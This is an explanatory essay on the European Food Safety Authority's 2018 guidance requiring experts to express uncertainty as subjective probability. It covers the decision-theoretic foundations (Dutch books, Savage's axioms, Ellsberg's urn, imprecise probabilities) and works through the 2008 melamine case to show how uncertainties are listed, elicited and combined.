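# Subjective probability in regulatory science and its precautionary critics, from food safety to AI risk

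## What EFSA asks of its experts and who objects

Subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person, given what they know, expects something to be true. Regulatory science is the scientific work behind decisions to permit, restrict or ban a product, substance or activity. Since 2018 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union agency that advises on risks in the food chain, has required its experts to report how uncertain their conclusions are and, as far as they can, to express that uncertainty as a probability. Critics reply that some kinds of ignorance cannot be expressed as a number, and that experts who supply one anyway will mislead the officials who act on it. People disagree in a similar way about the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, citing ignorance both as a reason to restrict the technology and as a reason not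 to.

### Who assesses and who decides

The European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), created EFSA to advise and left rule-making to others. EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, a short explainer for the public, describes an agency that has no laboratories and does no new research. Its experts collect and analyse existing studies, and the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' authorities decide what to do. For example, EFSA assessed whether certain neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, were safe for bees, and officials suspended some of their uses. EU law also required every food additive approved before 2009 to be re-evaluated. Based on EFSA's re-evaluations, officials have taken one food colour off the market and lowered the maximum levels for three other additives.

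Under Article 3 of the regulation, risk assessment has four steps: identifying a hazard, determining what harm it does, estimating people's exposure to it, and combining the results. Risk management is a separate process in which officials weigh policy options, considering the assessment and "other legitimate factors". The same article defines risk by the probability and severity of a harm to health. Probability was therefore part of EFSA's remit sixteen years before the agency told its experts how to express their uncertainty. The definition does not specify which kind of probability it means, and much of the later dispute concerns that question.

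Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, apply the same division to uncertainty. The experts, whom they call assessors, describe how uncertain the science is, and the officials, whom they call decision-makers, settle whether and how that uncertainty should change the decision. They divide the work this way because judging the evidence takes scientific training, while deciding what to do about weak evidence means weighing it against economics, law and a society's values. Food law often speaks of "ensuring" protection from harm, but complete certainty is impossible, so somebody has to choose how much is enough. Benford and colleagues leave that choice to the decision-makers and call the chosen level "practical certainty". The precautionary principle, which Article 7 of the regulation writes into food law, is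 also for decision-makers to apply. It allows them to take protective action before scientists have established a serious possible harm.

Assessors and officials still need to agree on the question early, because an assessor who does not know exactly what an official wants to find out cannot say how uncertain the answer is. They may have to revisit the question as the work goes on.

### Uncertainty, variability and two kinds of probability

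EFSA uses "uncertainty" to mean every limitation in the available knowledge that affects which answers to a question are possible and how probable each one is. For example, if only a few laboratories have measured a contaminant in rice, nobody knows its average concentration well. "Available" means available to the assessors in the time and with the resources they have, so a study they could not obtain before the deadline leaves them as uncertain as one that nobody has done. As Benford and colleagues accept, this means there is no single true uncertainty about a question. Two competent groups may differ in how uncertain they are, and the same group's uncertainty may be different a year later.

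Variability, unlike uncertainty, refers to real differences in the world, such as the spread of body weights in a population. A person of 50 kilograms and a person of 90 who eat the same portion of fish take in different doses per kilogram. Research can describe such differences more accurately but can't reduce them. An official might respond to uncertainty by paying for more studies, and to variability by trying to protect the people with the highest exposure. Variability also adds to uncertainty, because the more a contaminant varies from one sack of rice to the next, the more sacks a laboratory must test to estimate the average precisely.

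Frequentist probability is the long-run share of repeated trials in which something happens. If inspectors kept drawing jars at random from a large stock of honey, and 3 in every 100 exceeded the limit for some residue, the frequentist probability that a jar exceeds the limit would be 0.03. On the strict frequentist view, probability applies only to uncertainty that comes from this kind of variability. It cannot be assigned to doubts about the quality of a study, or about whether a result in rats carries over to people. Benford and colleagues point out that such doubts are often the important ones in EFSA's work.

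Subjective probability has no such restriction. For example, a newly found contaminant either damages human DNA at the levels present in the diet or does not, and there is no run of trials to count. A toxicologist who has read the evidence can still put the probability that it does at 0.1. This figure describes the toxicologist's state of knowledge (roughly, the odds at which they would be willing to bet). A colleague who knows other studies might say 0.3 without either of them having made a mistake. EFSA adopted this sense of probability. Assessors can still use frequentist results, but they have to reinterpret them as statements of what they themselves expect before combining them with other judgements.

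### The claim

EFSA published two documents on uncertainty analysis together in January 2018. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives assessors 39 pages of working instructions, built around flow charts. A longer opinion on principles and methods, by nearly the same group, explains the reasoning and reviews each technique. Both documents set an "unconditional" requirement that every EFSA assessment identify its sources of uncertainty and describe their combined effect on the conclusion, but neither prescribes a method. The Guidance also recommends basic training in probability judgements for all assessors.

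The opinion's central claim is that "uncertainty can be quantified for all well-defined questions and quantities, using subjective probability". A question or quantity is well-defined if the people involved can name an experiment or study that they agree would settle it with certainty, even if the study is impossible to carry out. The average body weight of everyone in the EU at a given moment is well-defined, for example, although no one could weigh the whole population at once. Conclusions in words can qualify too, because an assessor can turn any well-defined statement into a yes-or-no question, such as whether consumers' exposure to a substance exceeds a stated reference dose, and then give a probability for "yes". Where assessors cannot define the question, Benford and colleagues hold that a subjective probability would be out of place and that scientific assessment of any kind is of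 doubtful use.

EFSA asks its experts for one numerical expression of the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can manage. The opinion describes a separate number for each source as neither necessary nor possible. The expression can be a range or a bound, such as "less than 5%". The experts need some relevant evidence, because without any they can give no probability and draw no scientific conclusion. The number does not cover unknown unknowns, the possibilities that no assessor has thought of. Experts may also be unable to judge the size of some uncertainty even when the question is clear, in which case they must describe it in words next to the number.

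Given that last concession, the claim as worded is that a probability is possible in principle for any question of the right kind, whether or not a given panel can produce one. An expert who cannot give one therefore does not refute the claim. But the claim is also less informative than a regulator might hope, because it leaves open how often the questions that reach EFSA are of the right kind, and how often experts can answer them with a useful probability.

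### Why numbers rather than words

EFSA's experts had long expressed uncertainty in phrases, as most scientific advisers still do. The first objection to phrases is that they are ambiguous. Benford and colleagues cite repeated demonstrations that the same word means different things to different people. An official may read "low uncertainty" as a near guarantee when the author meant something weaker. Members of an expert working group may also all agree on "unlikely" without discovering that one of them means 2% and another 25%. Using numbers reveals such differences, so the group can argue about them.

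Experts may still express probabilities in words if the words are defined numerically. EFSA's public guide, *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, gives a scale adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. On this scale, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 90% and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10%.

EFSA's next reason is that many of the decisions officials make with its advice compare quantities. In the opinion's own example, assessors estimate that people take in 10 units of a substance and that 20 units is a safe dose. The true intake might still be above the true safe dose, so whether the substance is safe depends on how far off each estimate could be and how probable an error of that size is. If the assessors supply only the two estimates and the phrase "some uncertainty", the official has to guess that probability. The decision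 implies a guess even if nobody writes it down. Benford and colleagues conclude that someone will make a quantitative judgement in any case, and that it should be the people who know the evidence.

A word like "negligible" expresses two judgements, that the probability of harm is small and that a probability this small is acceptable. The assessor should make only the first. An expert who writes "negligible" or "no concern" has made a policy decision for the official, probably without noticing, and readers can't tell what level of risk the expert accepted. EFSA tells its experts to avoid such expressions unless those expressions have agreed definitions. When experts cannot quantify an uncertainty, they also may not call the outcome "likely" or "unlikely", because anyone who can choose between those words has a rough probability in mind and should state it.

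These reasons differ in strength. The objection to "negligible" is an objection to loaded words, and a more neutral vocabulary would partly meet it. Ambiguity is a stronger reason, because the remedy is to give each word an agreed numerical range, which concedes EFSA's point. The argument from comparison is the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on how people interpret the words. It does assume that the assessors can make the judgement better than the official would, which is an empirical question.

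EFSA also lets assessors answer with a plain yes or no when the law leaves no room for a percentage, as is often the case for products that require authorisation. Their certainty must reach the level that decision-makers have set or accepted, and they give their justification in the body of the assessment or an annex.

### From consultation to routine

The policy took more than a decade to develop. In December 2006 EFSA's Scientific Committee, which writes the methods shared by all the agency's expert panels, adopted an opinion on uncertainty in estimates of what people eat, and "strongly encouraged" the panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically. In 2012 the committee decided to extend the work to all risk assessment. EFSA released a draft for public comment on 18 June 2015. By the deadline of 10 September, according to EFSA's *Outcome of a public consultation on the draft Guidance document*,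 33 interested parties had sent 288 comments, which the agency answered under 41 themes.

A revised draft followed in March 2016, and over a trial year every panel and unit applied it to at least one assessment. The 2018 opinion lists 26 objections from the consultation, the trial and the academic literature, with a short reply to each. They range from the practical (it will take too long) to the fundamental (subjectivity is unscientific). In EFSA's January 2018 announcement, *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, Hans Verhagen, the head of its risk assessment department, reported that officials in plant health had found explicit uncertainty analysis helpful for their decisions. That is encouraging, but it is the agency's account of its own trial, and plant health was already using such analysis.

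EFSA also split one long draft into the two documents because of the trial. The committee adopted the Guidance in November 2017 and published it in January 2018. It took effect in general scientific areas from autumn 2018, with regulated products such as pesticides and additives to follow in stages. A companion guidance on communicating uncertainty came out in January 2019.

EFSA is not currently revising its uncertainty guidance. *Work-programme Scientific Committee cross-cutting guidance revision/development 2025-2027* (Maurici, 2025) set out the committee's current and planned projects in October 2025, and the uncertainty guidance was not among them. Consultation with the panels had produced a proposal on probabilistic risk assessment techniques, but it was not included in the list of new topics. EFSA has since drawn up a rule that its experts must re-evaluate each guidance document at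 least every five years (EFSA, *129th Scientific Committee Plenary meeting*, 2026), and it planned to put the new procedures into operation at the end of 2026. In July 2026 the committee heard the results of a preliminary evaluation of shared guidance documents more than five years old. The evaluation found the uncertainty guidance still valid, along with its companion on communication and the older guidance on eliciting expert judgement (EFSA, *131st Plenary meeting*, 2026). The full evaluation was due by autumn 2026, and EFSA plans to publish the final list of documents for revision in spring 2027.

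### The critics

The objections come from three groups with different aims. Scholars of precaution hold that probability suits only some kinds of incomplete knowledge, and they fear that a probability will make officials too confident to take precautions. The 2018 opinion replies by name to one of them, Andy Stirling, whose scheme separates risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Lofstedt and Bouder (2017), in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, place Brian Wynne, Marjolein van Asselt and Jeroen van der Sluijs among the critics of conventional, number-centred risk assessment. Some risk analysts, including Roger Flage and Terje Aven, use probabilities themselves but want advisers to look beyond them when describing uncertainty. Lofstedt and Bouder speak for the third group, researchers in risk communication. They drew in part on 51 interviews with policy-makers and regulators, and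 they found much to commend in EFSA's draft. But they worry that opponents of a decision may misuse published uncertainties, and that officials may come under pressure to regulate by hazard, meaning what a substance could do at some dose, instead of by the risk at the doses people actually encounter. They fear that so much openness about uncertainty will push officials into taking too many precautions.

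## Subjective probability as a bet: coherence, updating and their limits

EFSA's claim that assessors can quantify the uncertainty of any well-defined question comes from a theory that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed between the 1920s and the 1950s. They started from the idea that what a person would stake on a belief shows how strongly they hold it. Benford and colleagues take their definition of subjective probability from de Finetti and Savage. Their requirement that a question be well-defined fits the idea of belief as a bet, because people can settle a bet only if they agree on who has won.

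### Prices and lotteries

Suppose a bet pays 1 euro if a batch of rice is contaminated above a stated limit, and nothing otherwise. An assessor's probability that the batch is contaminated above that limit is the price in euros at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. If that price is 0.60 euros, their probability is 0.60.

Defining probability through bets is awkward because people's attitudes to money affect their choices. Someone may refuse a fair bet because they dislike gambling or cannot afford to lose, whatever they think of the rice. A comparison with a lottery avoids this problem. The assessor chooses between winning a prize if the batch is contaminated and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. They will probably choose the batch if only 5 balls are red, and the urn if 95 are. At some point in between they will have no preference,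 and the share of red balls at that point is their probability that the batch is contaminated. Because the prize is the same either way, their attitude to money doesn't affect the result. Benford and colleagues value such comparisons because people already agree on what a coin toss or a roll of dice means, which makes one expert's 0.1 comparable with another's.

### The sure-loss argument

An assessor can set a single price anywhere from 0 to 1, but pricing several bets at once brings constraints. Suppose they would pay 0.60 for a bet on "contaminated" and 0.50 for a bet on "not contaminated". A bookmaker sells them both bets for 1.10. Exactly one will pay 1, so the assessor loses 0.10 whatever the laboratory finds. If their prices were 0.40 and 0.50, the bookmaker would buy both bets from them for 0.90 and collect 1. The assessor avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1,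 which is the rule that the probability of "not contaminated" is 1 minus the probability of "contaminated".

The addition rule follows in the same way. Suppose bacteria may have entered a product at the farm or at the factory, but not at both. The assessor prices "farm" at 0.30, "factory" at 0.20 and "farm or factory" at 0.40. The bookmaker sells them the two separate bets for 0.50 and buys the combined bet from them for 0.40. If either separate bet pays the assessor 1, they owe 1 on the combined bet, so the payouts always cancel and the assessor loses 0.10. If they had priced "farm or factory" above 0.50, the bookmaker would have profited by reversing every trade. Only a price of 0.50, the sum of the other two, avoids a sure loss.

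Prices that follow the rules of probability are also enough to prevent a sure loss. When the assessor weights the possible results by those probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero, and so does any package of these bets. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative average. Decision theorists call such prices coherent.

Philosophers call this reasoning a Dutch book argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and people have argued ever since about what he meant to show and whether a sound version exists. An obvious objection is that EFSA's experts aren't actually betting, and an expert who foresaw the loss would decline the bet. The usual answer is that the loss only reveals an inconsistency, which is that the assessor values a certain 1 euro at 1.10, and that this inconsistency exists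 whether or not anybody exploits it. That seems right for EFSA's purposes, because its assessors have to use their probabilities in further calculations, and an assessor's two probabilities are unusable there if they add up to 1.10.

### Savage's axioms

Savage reached the same rules without bookmakers. He imagined a person choosing between acts whose consequences depend on which state of the world turns out to be the true one, and he set conditions (axioms) on the pattern of choices. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), describes the main ones in plain terms:

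- **Complete ranking.** The person can compare any two acts, either preferring one or being indifferent, and the rankings form a consistent order.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same consequence in some state, the person's choice between them does not depend on what that shared consequence is.
- **Independence from the size of the prize.** Someone who would rather stake 10 euros on rain than on sunshine would also rather stake 1,000 euros on rain.

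Savage proved that, under some further, more technical conditions, anyone who chooses in this way acts as if they assigned a single probability to every event and a single numerical value to every consequence, and always took the act with the highest expected value. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability, whether it concerns a fair coin or the re-election of Donald Trump. EFSA needs this result because it wants its experts to combine, in a single calculation, measured frequencies with judgements about matters such as the quality of a rat study.

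### Learning from a test

Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.20 that a new substance is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA. A laboratory test detects 80% of genotoxic substances (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Picture 1,000 substances about which the assessor knows as little as about this one. On their own figures 200 are genotoxic, and the test flags 160 of those. It also flags 80 of the 800 that are not genotoxic. So 160 of the 240 positive results are correct, and after a positive result the assessor's probability should be 160/240, or 0.67. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in symbols, where G stands for "genotoxic" and + for a positive result:

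P(G | +) = P(+ | G) × P(G) / [P(+ | G) × P(G) + P(+ | not G) × P(not G)] = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 0.67

After a negative result, the probability falls to 40/760, or about 0.05. Many people would guess that a positive result from a test with 80% sensitivity means an 80% probability. Benford and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at combining probabilities in their heads. EFSA therefore recommends calculating wherever possible, even if the calculation is very simple.

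The formula relates probabilities that the assessor holds before the test. That they should move to 0.67 after a positive result is a further claim. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with a sure-loss argument for planning to do so. Suppose the assessor plans to move only to 0.50. Before the test, a bookmaker sells them, for 0.67, a bet that pays 1 if the substance is genotoxic, with a full refund if the test is negative. That price is fair by the assessor's current probabilities. If the test is positive, the bookmaker buys the bet back at the assessor's new price of 0.50, and the assessor loses about 0.17. To make a loss certain, the bookmaker also sells them, before the test and for 0.04, a bet that pays 0.17 if the test is positive (also fair, since 0.24 × 0.17 is about 0.04). The assessor then loses about 0.04 overall whatever the test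 result.

Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that theorems of this type need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence might arrive. In the example, the assessor knows beforehand that they will learn only "positive" or "negative". If the laboratory instead reports that somebody mislabelled half the samples, the assessor has no plan and the argument gives no guidance.

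### Coherent experts who disagree

The rules described so far do not determine the assessor's starting probability of 0.20. A colleague who starts at 0.01 and trusts the same test moves to 0.07 after a positive result. Both experts are coherent, yet one now thinks the substance probably damages DNA and the other thinks it very probably does not. More evidence would bring them closer: after three independent positive results, their probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.84. But officials often have to decide before anyone has run that many tests, and experts who also disagree about the test's error rates may take much longer to converge.

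An expert who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0 will never raise it by updating, whatever the evidence. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, the economic theorists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) use smoking as their example. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless can remain certain through any number of studies without violating any of Savage's axioms, yet most of us would still call the belief irrational. They conclude that coherence is not enough to make a belief rational, because the belief must also fit the evidence.

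They make the same point with a case where there is no evidence. You see a notice for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites" and have no idea what either word means. What is the probability that all cydophines are abordites? You could say 50%, or you could get 25% by giving equal shares to four possibilities: the cydophines are a subclass of the abordites, the reverse is true, the two classes are separate, or neither tells you anything about the other. Any figure is coherent, but Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick one and insist that it is *the* probability. EFSA avoids this case by asking for a probability only when experts have some relevant evidence. That rule is sensible, but it isn't one of Savage's, because his complete ranking covers bets on cydophines too.

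### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's paper contains the best-known challenge to the axioms. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball at random, you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
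| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, choosing the known odds both times. Bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning, whereas the chance for bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet IV has a 2/3 chance, whereas the chance for bet III could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

No single set of probabilities fits these choices. If a person's probabilities of red, black and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*, preferring I to II means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*, which contradicts the first preference. The contradiction remains whatever the size of the prize. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what yellow pays, and within each pair yellow pays the same on both bets.

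Ellsberg gathered his answers informally and wanted controlled experiments. The pattern has held up since, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes it as ubiquitous in the real world. Ellsberg thought the reason was that people care about the quality of their information as well as the odds. After using all their evidence to reach an estimate, they can still ask how far to trust it. He called this property ambiguity, and decision theorists still do, although Andy Stirling uses the word for disagreement over which outcomes matter or how to describe them.

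Savage himself made the offending choices and stuck to them on reflection. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, went through his letters and found that he never denied this, even in private to de Finetti. He did not give up the theory. He meant it as an account of how people should choose, so no survey of how they do choose could refute it. He told his critics that he would consider better axioms if they could supply a fully worked-out system, which they could not do at the time.

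### Are the urn choices irrational?

Howard Raiffa, another early decision theorist, was drawn to the same choices as Savage but considered them a mistake, and thought people needed more practice in following the axioms. Ellsberg mentions a trick that supports Raiffa's view. If a person may bet on any colour, they can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. Their chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, the same as for red, so they have no reason to pay extra to bet on red. However, Ellsberg's subjects could not use this trick because he did not offer them a free choice of colour.

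In a more recent defence of Savage, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) consider choices made in sequence. Adapted to Ellsberg's urn, their cases run as follows. Before the draw, you may pay a fee that entitles you to $100 if the ball is yellow. Someone then tells you whether it is yellow. If it is not, you choose between betting on red and betting on black. By now the fee is spent and the yellow prize is gone, so whether you paid should make no difference. But viewed before the draw, your plan is a choice between bets I and II if you don't pay, and between III and IV if you do. If you stick to the plan that matches the common preferences, you will bet on red if you did not pay and on black if you did, which lets a sunk cost decide your bet. If you know that you won't stick to the plan, you may prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow, even though the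 information is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard both results as absurd. They suggest that people are misapplying a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet at unknown odds may have fixed them.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the odd results are trade-offs that arise naturally when information is poor. I think the exchange makes the sure-thing principle look better than it does in the one-off urn problem, since few people would defend the sunk-cost choice once they saw it laid out. But it doesn't help anyone decide which probability to put on black.

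Gilboa and colleagues concentrate on that gap. In their example, a public health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the exact probability of either. To satisfy the axioms, the official would have to pick probabilities and act on them. Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit that there is no basis for picking. The official could leave some options unranked and fall back on a default, which gives up the complete ranking, or could guard against the worst case, which violates the sure-thing principle. In their view, neither course is perfectly rational, and in some situations no course is. How far this troubles a regulator depends on how arbitrary the probabilities would be. A vaccine that an official is considering will normally have been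 through trials, and a probability that experts derive from trial data is far less arbitrary than a guess about cydophines.

The statistician Peter Walley instead dropped the assumption that a person has one price for each bet. An assessor might be willing to buy the bet on contaminated rice at up to 0.40, sell it at no less than 0.70, and decline to trade in between. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them, because the most they would pay for bets on "contaminated" and "not contaminated" together is 0.40 plus 0.30, or 0.70, and the pair is certain to pay 1. Avoiding a sure loss therefore requires a single probability only if buying and selling prices are assumed to be equal, and an assessor who has no idea what that price would be can reasonably reject the assumption.

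EFSA sides with Walley here. Benford and colleagues accept approximate probabilities, including wider ranges where the evidence is weaker, and acknowledge that traditional subjectivists, who use only precise probabilities, would not. Ellsberg's urn is therefore much less of a problem for EFSA than for Savage, because "between 0 and 2/3" is a good description of what anyone knows about the probability of drawing black. The drawback is that an official may not be able to tell from a range which option is better, and will then need a further rule for deciding.

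### Stating a probability and relying on it

EFSA holds that an assessor can always state a probability for a well-defined question. It also makes the stronger claim that this probability deserves weight in a public decision.

The weak claim is defensible once it allows ranges. Anyone willing to compare the contaminated batch with urns of known composition will produce a number or a range, and someone who cannot choose between the batch and any of the urns has in effect answered "between 0 and 1". That answer is coherent but useless to an official, so the weak claim does not guarantee a usable probability.

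The theorems give the strong claim much less support than they appear to. They concern a person who holds a belief, acts on it and bears the loss. When EFSA gives advice, these roles are divided: a panel states the probability, an official acts on it and consumers live with the result. A coherent panel does not contradict itself, and an official is entitled to expect that much. But coherence gives the official no reason to prefer this panel's figure to an equally coherent one from another panel. Any such reason has to come from the evidence behind the number and from how well experts of this kind have judged similar questions before. On the first of these, Benford and colleagues insist that expert judgement is not guesswork and that assessors must document the evidence and reasoning behind it. The betting theory does not require such documentation.

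Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which the difference between the two claims matters a great deal. A government is considering war against a country that it suspects of making nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree about the probability that the country will have working weapons within a year, and the best decision at 90% is different from the best decision at 20%. Both figures satisfy Savage's axioms, so a government that went to war on the higher figure could not justify its choice by saying that the figure was coherent. It would have to explain why that figure fitted the evidence better than the lower one.

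## How EFSA turns sources of uncertainty into one probability

A probability can be coherent without fitting the evidence, so EFSA asks its experts to reach theirs through a series of documented steps. A food scare from September 2008 helps to explain them. Milk products contaminated with melamine, a chemical used in plastics and glues, had made children in China severely ill. The EU did not allow imports of Chinese milk, but biscuits and chocolate made with Chinese milk powder could still reach European shops. The European Commission asked EFSA how this might affect consumers, and five days later EFSA published its *Statement of EFSA on risks for public health* (2008). The statement predates the Guidance by ten years, but Benford and colleagues used it to illustrate the methods in their 2018 opinion because it is short and involves many kinds of uncertainty. They stress that they were not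 reassessing melamine.

### Defining the question

Assessors define a question by naming a study or procedure that would settle it, at least in principle. They specify what someone would measure, in which population, when and under what conditions. Benford and colleagues advise them to check the draft question word by word, and to replace or define ambiguous words such as "high" and words that contain a policy judgement, such as "safe". Officials must agree to the main question, but the assessors can agree the smaller questions within an assessment among themselves.

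Benford and colleagues explain the test with a sports match. People can bet on the final score, because everyone will agree afterwards on what it was, but not on whether it will be a "good game". One spectator may love a tense goalless draw that bores another, and they could agree about everything that happened in the match and still disagree about who had won the bet. Defining a good game as one with at least three goals would make the question pass the test, but it would no longer be the question the first spectator cared about.

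The Commission's request had a similar weakness. The Commission asked about the "possible (worst-case) exposure of the European consumer" without specifying which consumer or how much they ate. For one exercise, Benford and colleagues asked instead whether the 95th percentile of European children's exposure from chocolate containing contaminated Chinese milk powder was above the health-based limit. (The 95th percentile is the level that only 5% of the children exceed.) Someone who could measure every child's intake could answer this. But the wording still doesn't specify which children count, and readers learn only from the accompanying text that the percentile refers to those who were exposed.

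Some properties are hard to define through a single study. For instance, nobody can directly observe that a substance is genotoxic. EFSA defines such properties using the procedure in legislation or official guidance, which lists the data experts need and the criteria for interpreting them. Answering "yes" to whether a substance is genotoxic then means that it would meet the criteria. This makes the question well-defined, but a substance could meet the criteria and still do no damage at the doses people get from food.

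### Conclusions in words

EFSA's experts often reach a conclusion by reading studies and weighing arguments, without any calculation. They call such an assessment qualitative. Benford and colleagues argue that a qualitative conclusion can still have a probability, because any well-defined conclusion answers a yes/no question, however the experts reached it. They were replying to people who objected to this during the trial of the draft guidance. Suppose a panel concludes from the literature that a plant pest will spread into the EU. The panel can define spreading as, for example, a breeding population somewhere in the EU within ten years, and then give a probability that this will happen. If there are more than two possible answers, it can ask about each one in turn. EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, an online tutorial for its experts, gives the same reason for expecting a probability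 even when the assessment contained no numbers.

This reply seems right, because a panel that cannot explain what would make its conclusion false has not told officials anything they can use. But the reworded question may be narrower than the one officials need answered. Once officials accept a question as a suitable basis for their decision, Benford and colleagues treat any doubt about its relevance as outside the uncertainty analysis. In their example, officials must decide about the whole EU but accept an assessment that covers only some member states. The experts then do not have to consider how the other states might differ. They could report a probability of 95% for the question they were given, while the answer to the officials' original question remained much more uncertain.

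### Listing the uncertainties and ranking them

Assessors next check every part of the assessment for things that could be wrong. The Guidance gives them a checklist with nine headings for data and other inputs, such as sampling, missing studies and extrapolation, and eleven for methods, such as omitted factors. The list is only meant to help them find uncertainties, so they should not spend long deciding which heading each one belongs under. EFSA was also preparing separate guidance on appraising the reliability and relevance of evidence, according to its *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026), and planned to adopt it in September 2026.

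In the melamine statement, Benford and colleagues found problems with both the exposure estimate and the safety limit. Nobody knew how accurate the laboratory measurements were. The experts had no data on milk powder, so they used the highest value that Chinese authorities had reported for infant formula. Their safety limit was a tolerable daily intake (the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk) of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It came from an earlier committee that had given no details of the study behind it.

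Assessors rank an uncertainty by its size and by how much it affects the result. The figures in the melamine statement show why both matter. The worst case for chocolate assumed a 20-kilogram child who ate 42 grams a day, of which a quarter was milk powder with 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram:

2,563 × 0.25 × 0.042 / 20 ≈ 1.35 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day

That is 2.7 times the tolerable intake. But the 2,563 came from a single company. The highest value from any other company was 619, and at that level the same child would take in about 0.32 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, below the tolerable intake. Whether the child exceeds the tolerable intake therefore depends heavily on how contaminated the powder is. An error in body weight matters much less, since the child in the worst case would have to weigh about 54 kilograms to stay within it.

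The ranking helps assessors decide which uncertainties to treat separately. They may judge all the uncertainties together in one step, which is quick and often the only option when advice is urgent. Or they can split the assessment into parts that need different experts, such as exposure and toxicity. The Guidance recommends treating the largest uncertainties separately, so that the experts can combine them by calculation and leave only the small ones to an overall judgement.

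Many assessments involve far less work than this. For pesticides and other products that need authorisation, a standardised procedure usually prescribes the studies, the default values and the calculations. For example, it often uses a safety factor of 100 to allow for differences between animals and people, and among people. Experts who follow the procedure look only for problems it does not cover, such as a study that departed from the official test guidelines. If they find none, they report that they checked, and the uncertainty analysis is finished.

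### Eliciting the judgements

Assessors should use statistical data where they are available. Where they are not, assessors use expert knowledge elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability judgements from experts while limiting known biases. The formal version takes a lot of time and needs a trained leader, so EFSA also allows simpler versions, including a structured discussion at an ordinary meeting. It recommends the simpler versions for ranking uncertainties and the formal version for those that matter most. In every version, the experts review the evidence before they judge and record their reasons afterwards. The published account names the experts and gives their judgements, but it does not show which expert made which judgement.

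Experts may give a range instead of a single figure. Benford and colleagues provide a scale of nine ranges, from "almost impossible" (0 to 1%) to "almost certain" (99 to 100%). An expert who is very unsure can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges that the evidence makes implausible. An expert who cannot cross out any has no probability to report, and the assessors must describe the answer as inconclusive or unknown. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 10% on this scale but 1 to 10% in EFSA's public guide. Such differences are a good reason for the Guidance's rule that assessors always print the range next to the words.

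### Combining the judgements

Suppose the melamine experts had given two such judgements (these figures are invented). They put the probability that the milk powder contains more than 600 milligrams of melamine per kilogram at no more than 5%. They also put the probability that a child with a high consumption eats more than 50 grams of chocolate a day at no more than 5%. If neither is true, a 20-kilogram child takes in at most 0.375 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is below the limit of 0.5. With the other figures held fixed, the conclusion that the child stays below the limit can be wrong only if the powder is more contaminated than the experts assumed, or the child eats more. If A and B stand for these two possibilities, the probability that at least one is true is:

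P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

The experts can therefore report a probability of at least 90% that the child stays below the limit, without knowing whether A and B are related. If A and B each have a probability of exactly 5%, the probability that at least one occurs is 5% when they always occur together, 9.75% when they are independent and 10% when they never occur together. Benford and colleagues give a similar example in which bounds of 10% and 5% add up to 15%. They call the method probability bounds analysis and recommend trying it first because it is simple.

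However, the bounds widen quickly. Ten possible failures at up to 5% each give a bound of 50%, which is unlikely to help an official. Assessors can often do better with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values for each input and calculates the result each time. But they must then specify how the inputs depend on each other, and a mistake about this can be serious when harm requires two things to go wrong together. If two safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25% if they are independent, but 5% if a common cause always makes them fail together.

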